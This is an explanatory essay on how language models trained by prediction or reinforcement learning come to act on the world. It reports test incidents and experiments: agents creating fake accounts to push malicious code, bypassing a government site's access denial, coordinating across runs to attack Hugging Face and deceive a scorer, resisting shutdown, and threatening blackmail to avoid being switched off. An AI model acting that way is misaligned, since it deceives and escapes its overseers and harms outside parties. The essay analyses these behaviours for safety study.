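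Ordinary pretraining is similar to a long series of erasure events, because the software scores predictions that nobody reads.

### An experiment with learners that shift their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners would change their own future data to improve their scores. They say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, but revealed to a learner only if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training. For example, a news recommender would be more accurate if it drove away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. A training method can leave that incentive hidden if it never connects recommendations with their effect on who reads the news later.

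In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best honest prediction was zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average total squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the one number lowers it to about 1.25.

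Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never took the shortcut. Each update compared the current predictions with the current numbers, so it corrected any drift away from zero. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of performance but added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this addition, the learners often took the shortcut, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier numbers to predict afterwards, so it scored well and was copied.

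Krueger and colleagues' second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner played against its own previous move. Defecting raised the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowered the next round's reward by 1. They set the learners to maximise only the immediate reward, so the learners should have defected. Population-based training again often produced cooperation.

Cooperation also arose without copying successful learners. A single learner using a standard method called Q-learning, set to give no weight to future rewards, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it had usually just cooperated and was collecting the benefit of that earlier move. It therefore credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned.

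As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's behaviour went to another. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the usual level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some settings. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training produced recommenders that were more accurate but also changed their readers' interests more. Only recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time showed this extra change, so a method that looks safe with weak learners may not be safe with stronger ones.

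These were very small learners in environments built to contain the shortcut. We can't infer from the results how often a language model would find such a shortcut, but they are good evidence that the same score can select for influence under one training procedure and not under another.

### Where the loop can close for language models

A language model's output can affect the text that later models learn from. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) lists several ways this can happen. People publish model-written text on web pages and carry out plans that a chatbot suggested. Other software takes the model's text as input, and people who learn about a subject from a chatbot may then write about it differently.

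In the loosest feedback loop, a model's output changes the web text that later models train on. Suppose a popular chatbot keeps telling users that a bank is about to fail, a run follows, and the next model trains on news reports of the run. The new model learns to predict those reports, but its training doesn't reinforce whatever made the old chatbot give its warnings. Successive models could drift towards a self-fulfilling prediction in this way, as the coin forecasts drifted to 75%, and the drift could do real damage even if no model aimed at it.

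A model influences its training data more directly when developers train it on its own conversations with users. For example, a chatbot that ends every reply with a yes-or-no question gets answers that are easy to predict. If developers fine-tune it to predict what users write, its loss will be lower than that of a chatbot that asks open questions. Predicting the answers better doesn't in itself make the chatbot ask more yes-or-no questions. But if developers ran both chatbots and kept the one with the lower loss on its own conversations, they would be selecting for yes-or-no questions.

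In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) warn that a similar way of choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, would create pressure to steer the world if the choice were based on errors after deployment. Suppose one checkpoint forecasts a 50% chance of a bank run and another forecasts 99%. Developers publish each one's forecasts in ten separate towns, where depositors panic if the forecast is 80% or higher. The 99% checkpoint has the lower total loss unless at least two of its ten predicted runs fail to happen. If each of those runs has a 99% chance of happening, independently of the others, that checkpoint has the lower loss 99.6% of the time. On a large archive in which half the banks had runs, the 50% checkpoint would have a much lower loss.

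The important difference is where the test data come from. In the ten-town comparison, each checkpoint helped create the data that developers judged it on, much as the learners did in population-based training. Bengio and colleagues' design uses only fixed data to choose between checkpoints, and leaves any choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to explicit rules in the surrounding software.

Feedback can also arrive within a single session. An agent can post a message online, read the replies and post again with those replies in its prompt. Kulveit and colleagues count this kind of learning from the prompt, along with live web search, as a minimal closed loop. The model's parameters don't change during the session, so training hasn't reinforced anything. But a character that already has a goal can use the replies to pursue it better, for example by dropping an argument that persuaded no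 one.

### Whether feedback turns a predictor into an agent

Kulveit and colleagues expect closed loops to make language models more like agents. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the difference between what an organism predicts and what it senses. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. On this view, a language model's outputs are already actions. The main difference from an animal is that the model mostly doesn't perceive the effects of its actions, because they reach its training data slowly or not at all.

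They predict that as the delay shrinks, models will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them more agentic. This would require successive models to be similar enough to treat one another's actions as their own. They also expect feedback to increase self-awareness, and compare a language model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help that person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better.

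The paper offers a theory but no experiment, and its central prediction doesn't follow from the loop alone, because a model can learn from the effects of its outputs without training ever reinforcing the outputs that caused them. In active inference, the error that corrects an animal's beliefs also drives its movements, whereas in language-model pretraining it changes only the model's predictions of the recorded text. Krueger and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train learners that faced a closed loop in every round, with a clear reward for exploiting it, and almost none of them exploited it.

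The Q-learning result makes this less reassuring, because a method meant to ignore the future picked up the longer-term behaviour by accident. That depended on the learner estimating the value of its own actions from the rewards that followed, which next-token prediction doesn't do. So Kulveit and colleagues' prediction seems weak for a model that developers only retrain on new text, and stronger for one whose outputs they select by results.

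Developers have commercial reasons to do the latter because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, customers want models that adapt quickly and act independently. Developers can produce such models without relying on prediction error, by directly rewarding actions that get the desired result.

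## How text becomes action

A language model outputs only text, whether developers train it to predict or to get results. That text affects the world when software runs it as a command or when people read it and act on it.

### One cycle of a tool-using system

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Priya to a time next week when both are free. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, first puts together a prompt containing the request, today's date and a description of the two commands the software accepts, one for finding free times and one for moving a meeting.

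The model continues this text one token at a time. When it has written a complete command, the scaffold stops it, passes the command to the calendar program and adds the program's reply to the end of the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer text. The whole task might take four cycles:

| Cycle | The model writes | The scaffold does | New text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_free_times(Priya, next week) | Searches both calendars | Tuesday 10:00, Wednesday 14:00 |
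| 2 | move_meeting(Tuesday 10:00) | Asks the calendar to move the meeting | Failed: no room available |
| 3 | move_meeting(Wednesday 14:00) | Moves the meeting and emails Priya | Meeting moved |
| 4 | Your meeting with Priya is now on Wednesday at 14:00. | Shows the message to the user and stops | None |

In the third cycle, Priya's week changed because a program treated a short string of characters as an instruction. Without that scaffold, the model could have written the same string in response to the same prompt, and the meeting would have stayed on Thursday.

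The network's parameters are identical in all four cycles. The system recovered from the failed attempt only because the words "no room available" were in the prompt when the model ran again. Longer-term memory works the same way, since the scaffold stores earlier text and later pastes it back into the prompt. *Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) describes this memory as just another form of context.

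Connecting a model to a calendar, a bank account or a command line lets it do more without changing the objective it was trained on. So knowing the training objective isn't enough to judge how much the model can affect.

### Acting without a goal

Even a base model could act through a scaffold. The web includes some records of people working on computers, in which commands alternate with the machine's responses. Suppose someone gives a base model the beginning of a competent server operator's log, ending with a warning that the disk is 97% full. The most likely next line is a command that looks for files to delete, so the model predicts one.

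If the model kept writing after a command, it would also predict the machine's response and the operator's next command, and the whole log would be made up. A scaffold can make the log real by stopping the model after each command, running the command on an actual server, and pasting in the server's response.

This system would look persistent. If a command fails, the log ends with an error message, and competent operators usually respond to an error by trying something else, so the most likely continuation is another attempt. The system will tend to stop trying once the disk has space, because operators stop at that point.

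The predictor would also reproduce the operators' mistakes. Suppose that in logs like this one, the operator deletes temporary files 90% of the time, moves data elsewhere 8% of the time and deletes the backups by mistake 2% of the time. An accurate model assigns those probabilities to the three continuations, and the software picks one at random according to them. If a company runs the system on 500 servers, about ten will lose their backups. The prediction loss rewards the model for giving the mistake a 2% probability, whereas an agent that chose commands for their effect on the servers would not delete the backups.

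A model whose output affects the world therefore does not necessarily have a goal about the world, even when a series of its commands leads to one result. One could reasonably say that the combined system of model, scaffold and log has the goal of freeing the disk, because it keeps trying until it succeeds. But that goal came from the opening of the log, and a different opening would give the system a different goal.

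In practice, a base model would be clumsy at this work. Post-training makes models much better at it but also makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A model that avoids the operators' mistakes may be trying to keep the servers healthy, or predicting what a more careful operator would do.

### Effects through readers

A model with no tools can still affect the world, because people who read its text go on to vote, spend money and make decisions at work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how large this influence can be, using four experiments with a total of 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

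In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

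The human persuaders had strong incentives. Except for the randomly recruited ones, they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Both columns below are in points on the 100-point scale, and the first compares each group with the control group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
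|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters tried a second time after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than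 the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

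Most of the influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The conversations about donations no longer had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. One conversation therefore probably won't change someone's politics for long, but an effect that lasts ten minutes is enough to get a donation, a password or a signature.

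These results measure what happens when a model produces persuasive text for a willing reader. They don't show that the models wanted to persuade anyone, since the researchers instructed them to. The participants were paid volunteers, and most people won't read a stranger's arguments for a quarter of an hour.

### Agents on the live internet

In July 2026, an agent in a safety test used both commands and persuasion. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data inside a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To test the limits of what the models could do, AISI gave them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

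In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, though many were steps in one sustained effort. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

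In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. The project's maintainer had to approve any change, so the agent created fake identities to press for approval, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

AISI attributes the behavior to the agents trying to complete the task. Mistakes in some of the prompts made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and the agents weren't explicitly told not to deceive people. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also couldn't determine when the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning and when they treated them as part of the exercise.

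The goal of finding the data came from the prompt, much as the goal of freeing the disk came from the log. A network might well have moved on to outside targets if it was predicting what a determined hacker would do, or if it had learned in training to finish tasks by whatever means worked. The 19 actions fit both explanations.

Later experiments show that the choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the record of the most serious run. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Because the models all continued from the same situation, the scaffold and the earlier text can't explain most of the gap.

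It is much less clear which part of their training explains this. These models went through pretraining and several kinds of post-training, and they may also differ in size and data. Newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training helped, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would need to run a base model and differently post-trained versions of it in the same scaffold, starting from the same record.

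In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending requested data from a government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, Australian officials said the site denied the request and the agent then got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. The site held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

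The agent entered the site on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI learned of it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Accounts differ on whether the agent was in training or undergoing an evaluation, which affects what we can conclude about objectives from the case. If it was in training and was rewarded for the answer, the training may have reinforced getting around restrictions. An evaluation would not have changed the network. OpenAI agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. Kumari says this happened during an evaluation.

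### Whether these systems are stable enough to have goals

Perrier and Bennett deny that language model agents are agents in the normal sense. They argue that something must meet four conditions before it can have goals and plans. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent during a session, it must remain the same agent from one session to the next, and its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another.

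They think language models make all four hard to meet. The network retains nothing from one call to the next, and the software picks its outputs partly at random. Slightly rewording the prompt can change those outputs a great deal. The network receives everything as text, including its goal.

In the calendar example, the agent is hard to identify. The network may be serving thousands of other people at once, the goal is one line of the prompt, and the memory is a file that the scaffold keeps. If someone changed "Priya" to "Peter" in that file between cycles, the system would start rearranging a different meeting and show no sign of the change. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly argues that a system can appear continuous by carrying text forward, without any internal state that preserves its identity.

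One objection is that people also forget things and change their minds. Perrier and Bennett reply that a person persists however anyone describes them, while a language model agent depends on its description. Another objection is that only performance matters. They answer that unstable identity makes performance unreliable on complex tasks, where the stakes may be high. They think better scaffolds help but can't remove the problem without giving up some of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

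A goal can last without a stable agent behind it, even though their description of the machinery is accurate. A series of strangers can build a wall if each one reads the plan and the notes left by the last. A scaffold can preserve a goal in the same way, but how well it does so depends on its design. Suppose a long-running system replaces its records with a new summary 50 times, and each rewrite has a 2% chance of garbling the goal. If the model writes each summary from the previous one alone, the goal has a 36% chance of surviving all 50 rewrites. If the scaffold also includes the user's original request in every prompt, the model can correct an error when it writes the next summary.

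The Mythos 5 investigation provides some evidence about a more recent system than those Perrier and Bennett discussed. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions and repeatedly edited it to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An agent whose goals shifted with small changes of wording should have been easier to divert. The replays also suggest that the model's goal was fairly stable, since it still attacked about five times in six despite the randomness in its outputs.

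Other findings fit Perrier and Bennett's account better. Mythos 5's actions were much more stable than the reasons it gave for them. It would agree that attacking the target would be harmful and then attack it anyway, or justify the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. It is debatable whether this was one agent or several, but the effort continued from one run to the next even though the runs shared no internal state.

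The newer evidence therefore weakens the practical side of Perrier and Bennett's argument more than the philosophical side. It comes mostly from one model doing one kind of task under very permissive conditions, so it doesn't show that long-running agents are reliable in general. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring how stable an agent's identity and goals are before, during and after deployment, and *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) addresses how to do so. Those measurements should also cover the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps pursuing a goal after learning it should stop.

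## What reinforcement learning adds

An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks is more likely to keep working when it should stop. Pretraining can't reward finishing a task, because it only compares the model's predictions with text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, and its score can depend on what happens after a person or program acts on it.

### Reinforcing what the model writes

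The basic method is the policy gradient, where "policy" means a system's probabilities of choosing each output. The model writes an output y, a person or program gives it a reward R(y), and the training software moves the parameters in the direction

R(y) × gradient of log p(y)

Averaged over many outputs, this direction raises the expected reward fastest. Pretraining also adjusts the parameters to raise log p(y), but there y is a recorded text, and what the text led to doesn't affect the update. In reinforcement learning, y is the model's own output, and the reward determines how strongly the software reinforces it.

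The effect on a single choice is easy to calculate. When the model picks option v and receives reward r(v), the update raises the score z(v) in proportion to r(v)[1 − p(v)]. When it picks another option w, the update lowers z(v) in proportion to r(w)p(v). Weighting these changes by how often the model makes each choice gives

average change in z(v) ∝ p(v) × [r(v) − average reward]

Options with better results than average therefore become more likely. The accurate predictor of server logs described earlier deleted temporary files 90% of the time, moved data 8% of the time and deleted the backups 2% of the time. Suppose developers train it further with a reward of 1 if the server is healthy the next day and 0 if the backups are gone. The average reward is 0.98, and the changes for the three actions are proportional to 0.018, 0.0016 and −0.0196, so training steadily removes the mistake.

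Now suppose the reward is the amount of disk space freed, which is 0.5 for either sensible action and 1 for deleting the backups. The average reward is 0.51, so the change for deleting the backups is 0.0098. The model starts with the same probabilities as before, but training makes the operators' occasional mistake more likely and both sensible actions less likely.

In a long task, the simplest version of reinforcement learning multiplies the update for every token the model wrote by the same final reward. A command from the first minute can therefore become more likely because of something that happened three hours later. If a model were trained this way to publish forecasts that come true, it would be rewarded for predicting a bank's failure even if the bank failed only because the prediction frightened depositors into withdrawing their money.

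### How far the score reaches

To train a chat assistant on human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict their judgements, and use its output as the reward. This reward depends on the impression an answer makes, so an answer can score well for being right, but also for flattering the reader or sounding more certain than it should.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the correct one or running code against tests. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) point out that such a score gives the model little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If the model only writes an answer, it can't improve its score by changing anything in the outside world.

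Long tasks with tools differ because the score depends on the state of an environment after many actions. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to gain control of the machine and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward, which reinforced searching for unintended access as well as completing the post.

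Outcomes can also influence training that uses only the prediction loss. For example, developers may let a model attempt a task many times, then train it to predict only the transcripts of successful attempts. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first update points in the same direction as the policy gradient, because failed attempts contribute nothing to either. If developers kept only the server logs in which the backups survived, a model trained to predict those logs would delete temporary files 92% of the time, move data 8% of the time and never delete the backups.

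The model still can't lower its loss by changing events, but someone chose the record for its results, and repeating the process selects for results again. To know whether a model's training rewarded consequences, we need to know where the text came from and why developers kept it, not just that the model learned by prediction.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

Rewards are usually imperfect, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Training then maximises

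expected reward − β × Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability for output y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It has the same form as the second term of the average prediction loss, and becomes large when the new model often does things the base model would almost never do.

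The best possible policy has a simple formula:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp[R(y)/β] / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p*(y)]. The sum can't be negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so no other policy does better.

Suppose the base model gives one output a probability of 0.001, that output earns a reward of 1, every other output earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the output's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000. Its weight becomes 22.03, against 0.999 for all other outputs combined, so the trained model produces it about 96% of the time.

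The penalty gives better protection against behaviour that was extremely unlikely to begin with. With the same reward and β, an output that started at a probability of one in a billion ends at about two in 100,000. But halving β would raise that probability to 33%, so the protection depends heavily on β, which developers choose partly by trial and error. Only a base probability of exactly zero rules out an output under every setting, and language models almost never assign one.

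### Why a good predictor can be a poor anchor

The penalty makes sense if the base model behaves like someone trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty becomes unreliable when the base model only predicts what a trustworthy person would do, even if it predicts very well.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't work like ordinary distance. Suppose an operator never deletes backups, but a model trained to imitate the operator has a 1% chance of doing so. The divergence from the operator to the model is only 0.01, so the model looks like an excellent imitation. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the operator, because the policy sometimes deletes backups and the operator never does.

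The main result is about an idealised Bayesian imitator that predicts the human's behaviour by Solomonoff induction, which favours simpler explanations. For each explanation, there is a slightly longer one in which the human behaves as before until a particular event first happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the longer explanation has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and past data can't change that ratio because both have predicted the same actions.

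When the event happens, the imitator must still assign the reward-seeking explanation about a millionth of the weight. A policy trained for reward can behave as this explanation predicts from then on. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. If the lifetime reward exceeds the penalty for this total divergence, the penalty won't prevent the change.

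More training data helps very little, because even a very large dataset leaves out some simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and Hutter used the same preference for simplicity to argue that pure imitation is probably safe. A predictor that gives a millionth of its weight to a strange explanation will very rarely act on it. Reinforcement learning makes this argument much weaker, because it can find the rare behaviour and make it common.

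To test whether real models have a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base model Mixtral playing the student. The agent received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They also used Mixtral as the anchor and limited the agent's divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the program that scored the replies treated silence as neutral, so the agent reliably received half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those, Mixtral also predicted silence. When another model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

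A limit of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The base model had given too much probability to a simple pattern that people don't follow, and training for reward exploited that error. Cohen and colleagues also found that lengthening the conversation without raising the limit didn't make silence less frequent, so a small average divergence per token can be misleading.

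The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's reward-seeking policy is simple because it earns a high reward, while silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator, so we can infer little from it about how soon a real anchor would fail, but it is a good reason not to assume that better prediction will make the penalty safer. Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring instead to the cautious imitator described earlier, which asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models.

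### Conditioning a predictor or creating an agent

The formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probability as the prior and exp[R(y)/β] as the evidence. On this reading, known as the conditioning hypothesis, a post-trained model still predicts how a document continues, as the base model does. The only change is that it now makes this prediction given that the result is the sort of text that scores well.

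The hypothesis fits emergent misalignment, in which a few thousand examples of flawed code seem to act as evidence about the assistant's character. It also fits research cited by Alparslan and colleagues, which suggests that training with verifiable rewards mainly makes the model more likely to use solutions the base model could already find.

However, the formula describes a model's outputs, not how the network produces them. A network that plans to get a high reward and one that predicts high-scoring text could assign the same probabilities in training but behave differently elsewhere. Training also usually stops before it reaches the best policy, and developers can make the penalty very weak.

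Even a perfectly conditioned predictor could be dangerous, depending on what developers condition it on. If they condition it on the text being polite, it predicts what polite people would write. But if they condition it on a bank run following the text, it predicts text that would have caused one, which is also what an agent trying to cause a bank run would write. So even if post-training only conditions the model, it doesn't follow that the system has no goal about the world.

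The two views differ somewhat on what remains of the original predictor. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested this on models from the early period of chat assistants, mainly the Llama 2 and OLMo families. They compared how well base models and versions of them trained on human preferences could predict text from nine collections, including news, scientific papers and conversations with assistants. The preference-trained models were consistently worse, even on the conversations. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on training text from the same collections didn't close the gap.

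The trained models had become much better at predicting their own output. On that output, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. Even after they adjusted the sampling to make the overall variety of wording similar, the preference-trained model reused long phrases in the same order across many answers, while the base model did not.

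Li and colleagues suggest that any successful agent needs to be predictable to itself. Someone who arranges a meeting in another city has to count on catching the train. A predictor of other people's text must preserve the uncertainty about what those people will do. This is a plausible reason why acting and predicting might conflict, but the results don't show that the models had goals. A predictor conditioned to write one kind of answer would also become more repetitive, and poorer prediction after fine-tuning might only mean that the fine-tuning was too brief to undo the earlier training.

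### Instrumental behaviour during post-training

If reinforcement learning produces agents with goals about the world, one might expect instrumental behaviour to increase during this training. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for comparing how often models show such behaviour. Its 76 written scenarios cover behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted actions. In one, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and the model being tested has to say what subtle steps the AI might take.

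Alparslan and colleagues used the benchmark to follow a single model through its post-training. They tested sixteen saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available reasoning model, with the same scenarios. GPT-4o judged how far each response showed the behaviour in question, and they counted scores of at least 0.5 out of 1. The table gives the rate at some of the main stages:

| Stage of post-training | Responses showing instrumental behaviour |
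|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

The final model showed less instrumental behaviour than it had before reinforcement learning. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training. This is evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more such behaviour. The decline may reflect what the rewards measured, since rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems gives a model little reason to seek power.

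Most of the rise in the middle came from the training on preferred answers, before the main reinforcement learning began. The rise is also uncertain. The peak of 46.1% is well above the rates of 34% and 38% at the neighbouring checkpoints, and a single scenario changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses but only 55% of those at the peak checkpoint.

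The researchers also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model can write more than that before it answers, so the decline could partly reflect later versions using more of those tokens for reasoning. The study has no results for the base model. Its results also don't establish whether a model is disposed to carry out a deceptive plan, since a model can describe one in reply to a leading question without having that disposition, or stop describing such plans and still have it.

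### Resistance to shutdown

Experiments that give a model tools come closer to testing what it would do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

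Reinforcement learning offers a straightforward explanation. If training rewards completed tasks, a run that ends halfway receives less reward, and the policy gradient strengthens the behavior that kept other runs going. This can happen even if the model doesn't value its own survival. But the experiment doesn't compare these models with their base versions, and a model that was only predicting what a resourceful problem-solver would do might also treat the shutdown script as another obstacle.

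Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining in the instruction how to shut down. They got the same result when they said the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which a model strongly attached to its survival should have resisted.

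Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks the evidence for catastrophic resistance is weak because it comes from one study of one task, and the test involved no serious harm. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4, and further clarification reduced it. He also points out that the instrumental argument requires assumptions about all of an agent's goals. For example, staying switched on may help an agent solve mathematics problems, but an agent that also cares about people's wishes could still prefer to shut down.

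These are good reasons not to infer much about catastrophes. But the first objection applies to any experiment that researchers could safely run. And o3 and GPT-5 behaved well only after someone told them to allow shutdown, which is less reassuring because people who deploy agents won't foresee every situation that needs such an instruction.

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A model trained only to predict text might write the same threat, because a story that introduces both facts seems to be heading towards blackmail. Testing the base model with the same emails would help show how much of the behaviour came from post-training.

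### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent software with a known weakness and asked it to use that weakness to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that some were impossible.

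The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

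Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag without completing the task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They tried to deceive the scorer and attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records there of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check. If so, the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

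METR concludes that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's own technical report puts more emphasis on attempts to find solutions. METR's version is a more worrying sign of what reinforcement learning adds, because an agent that steals an answer is still trying to produce the right output, while one that studies and tampers with the scorer is trying to control how its output is judged.

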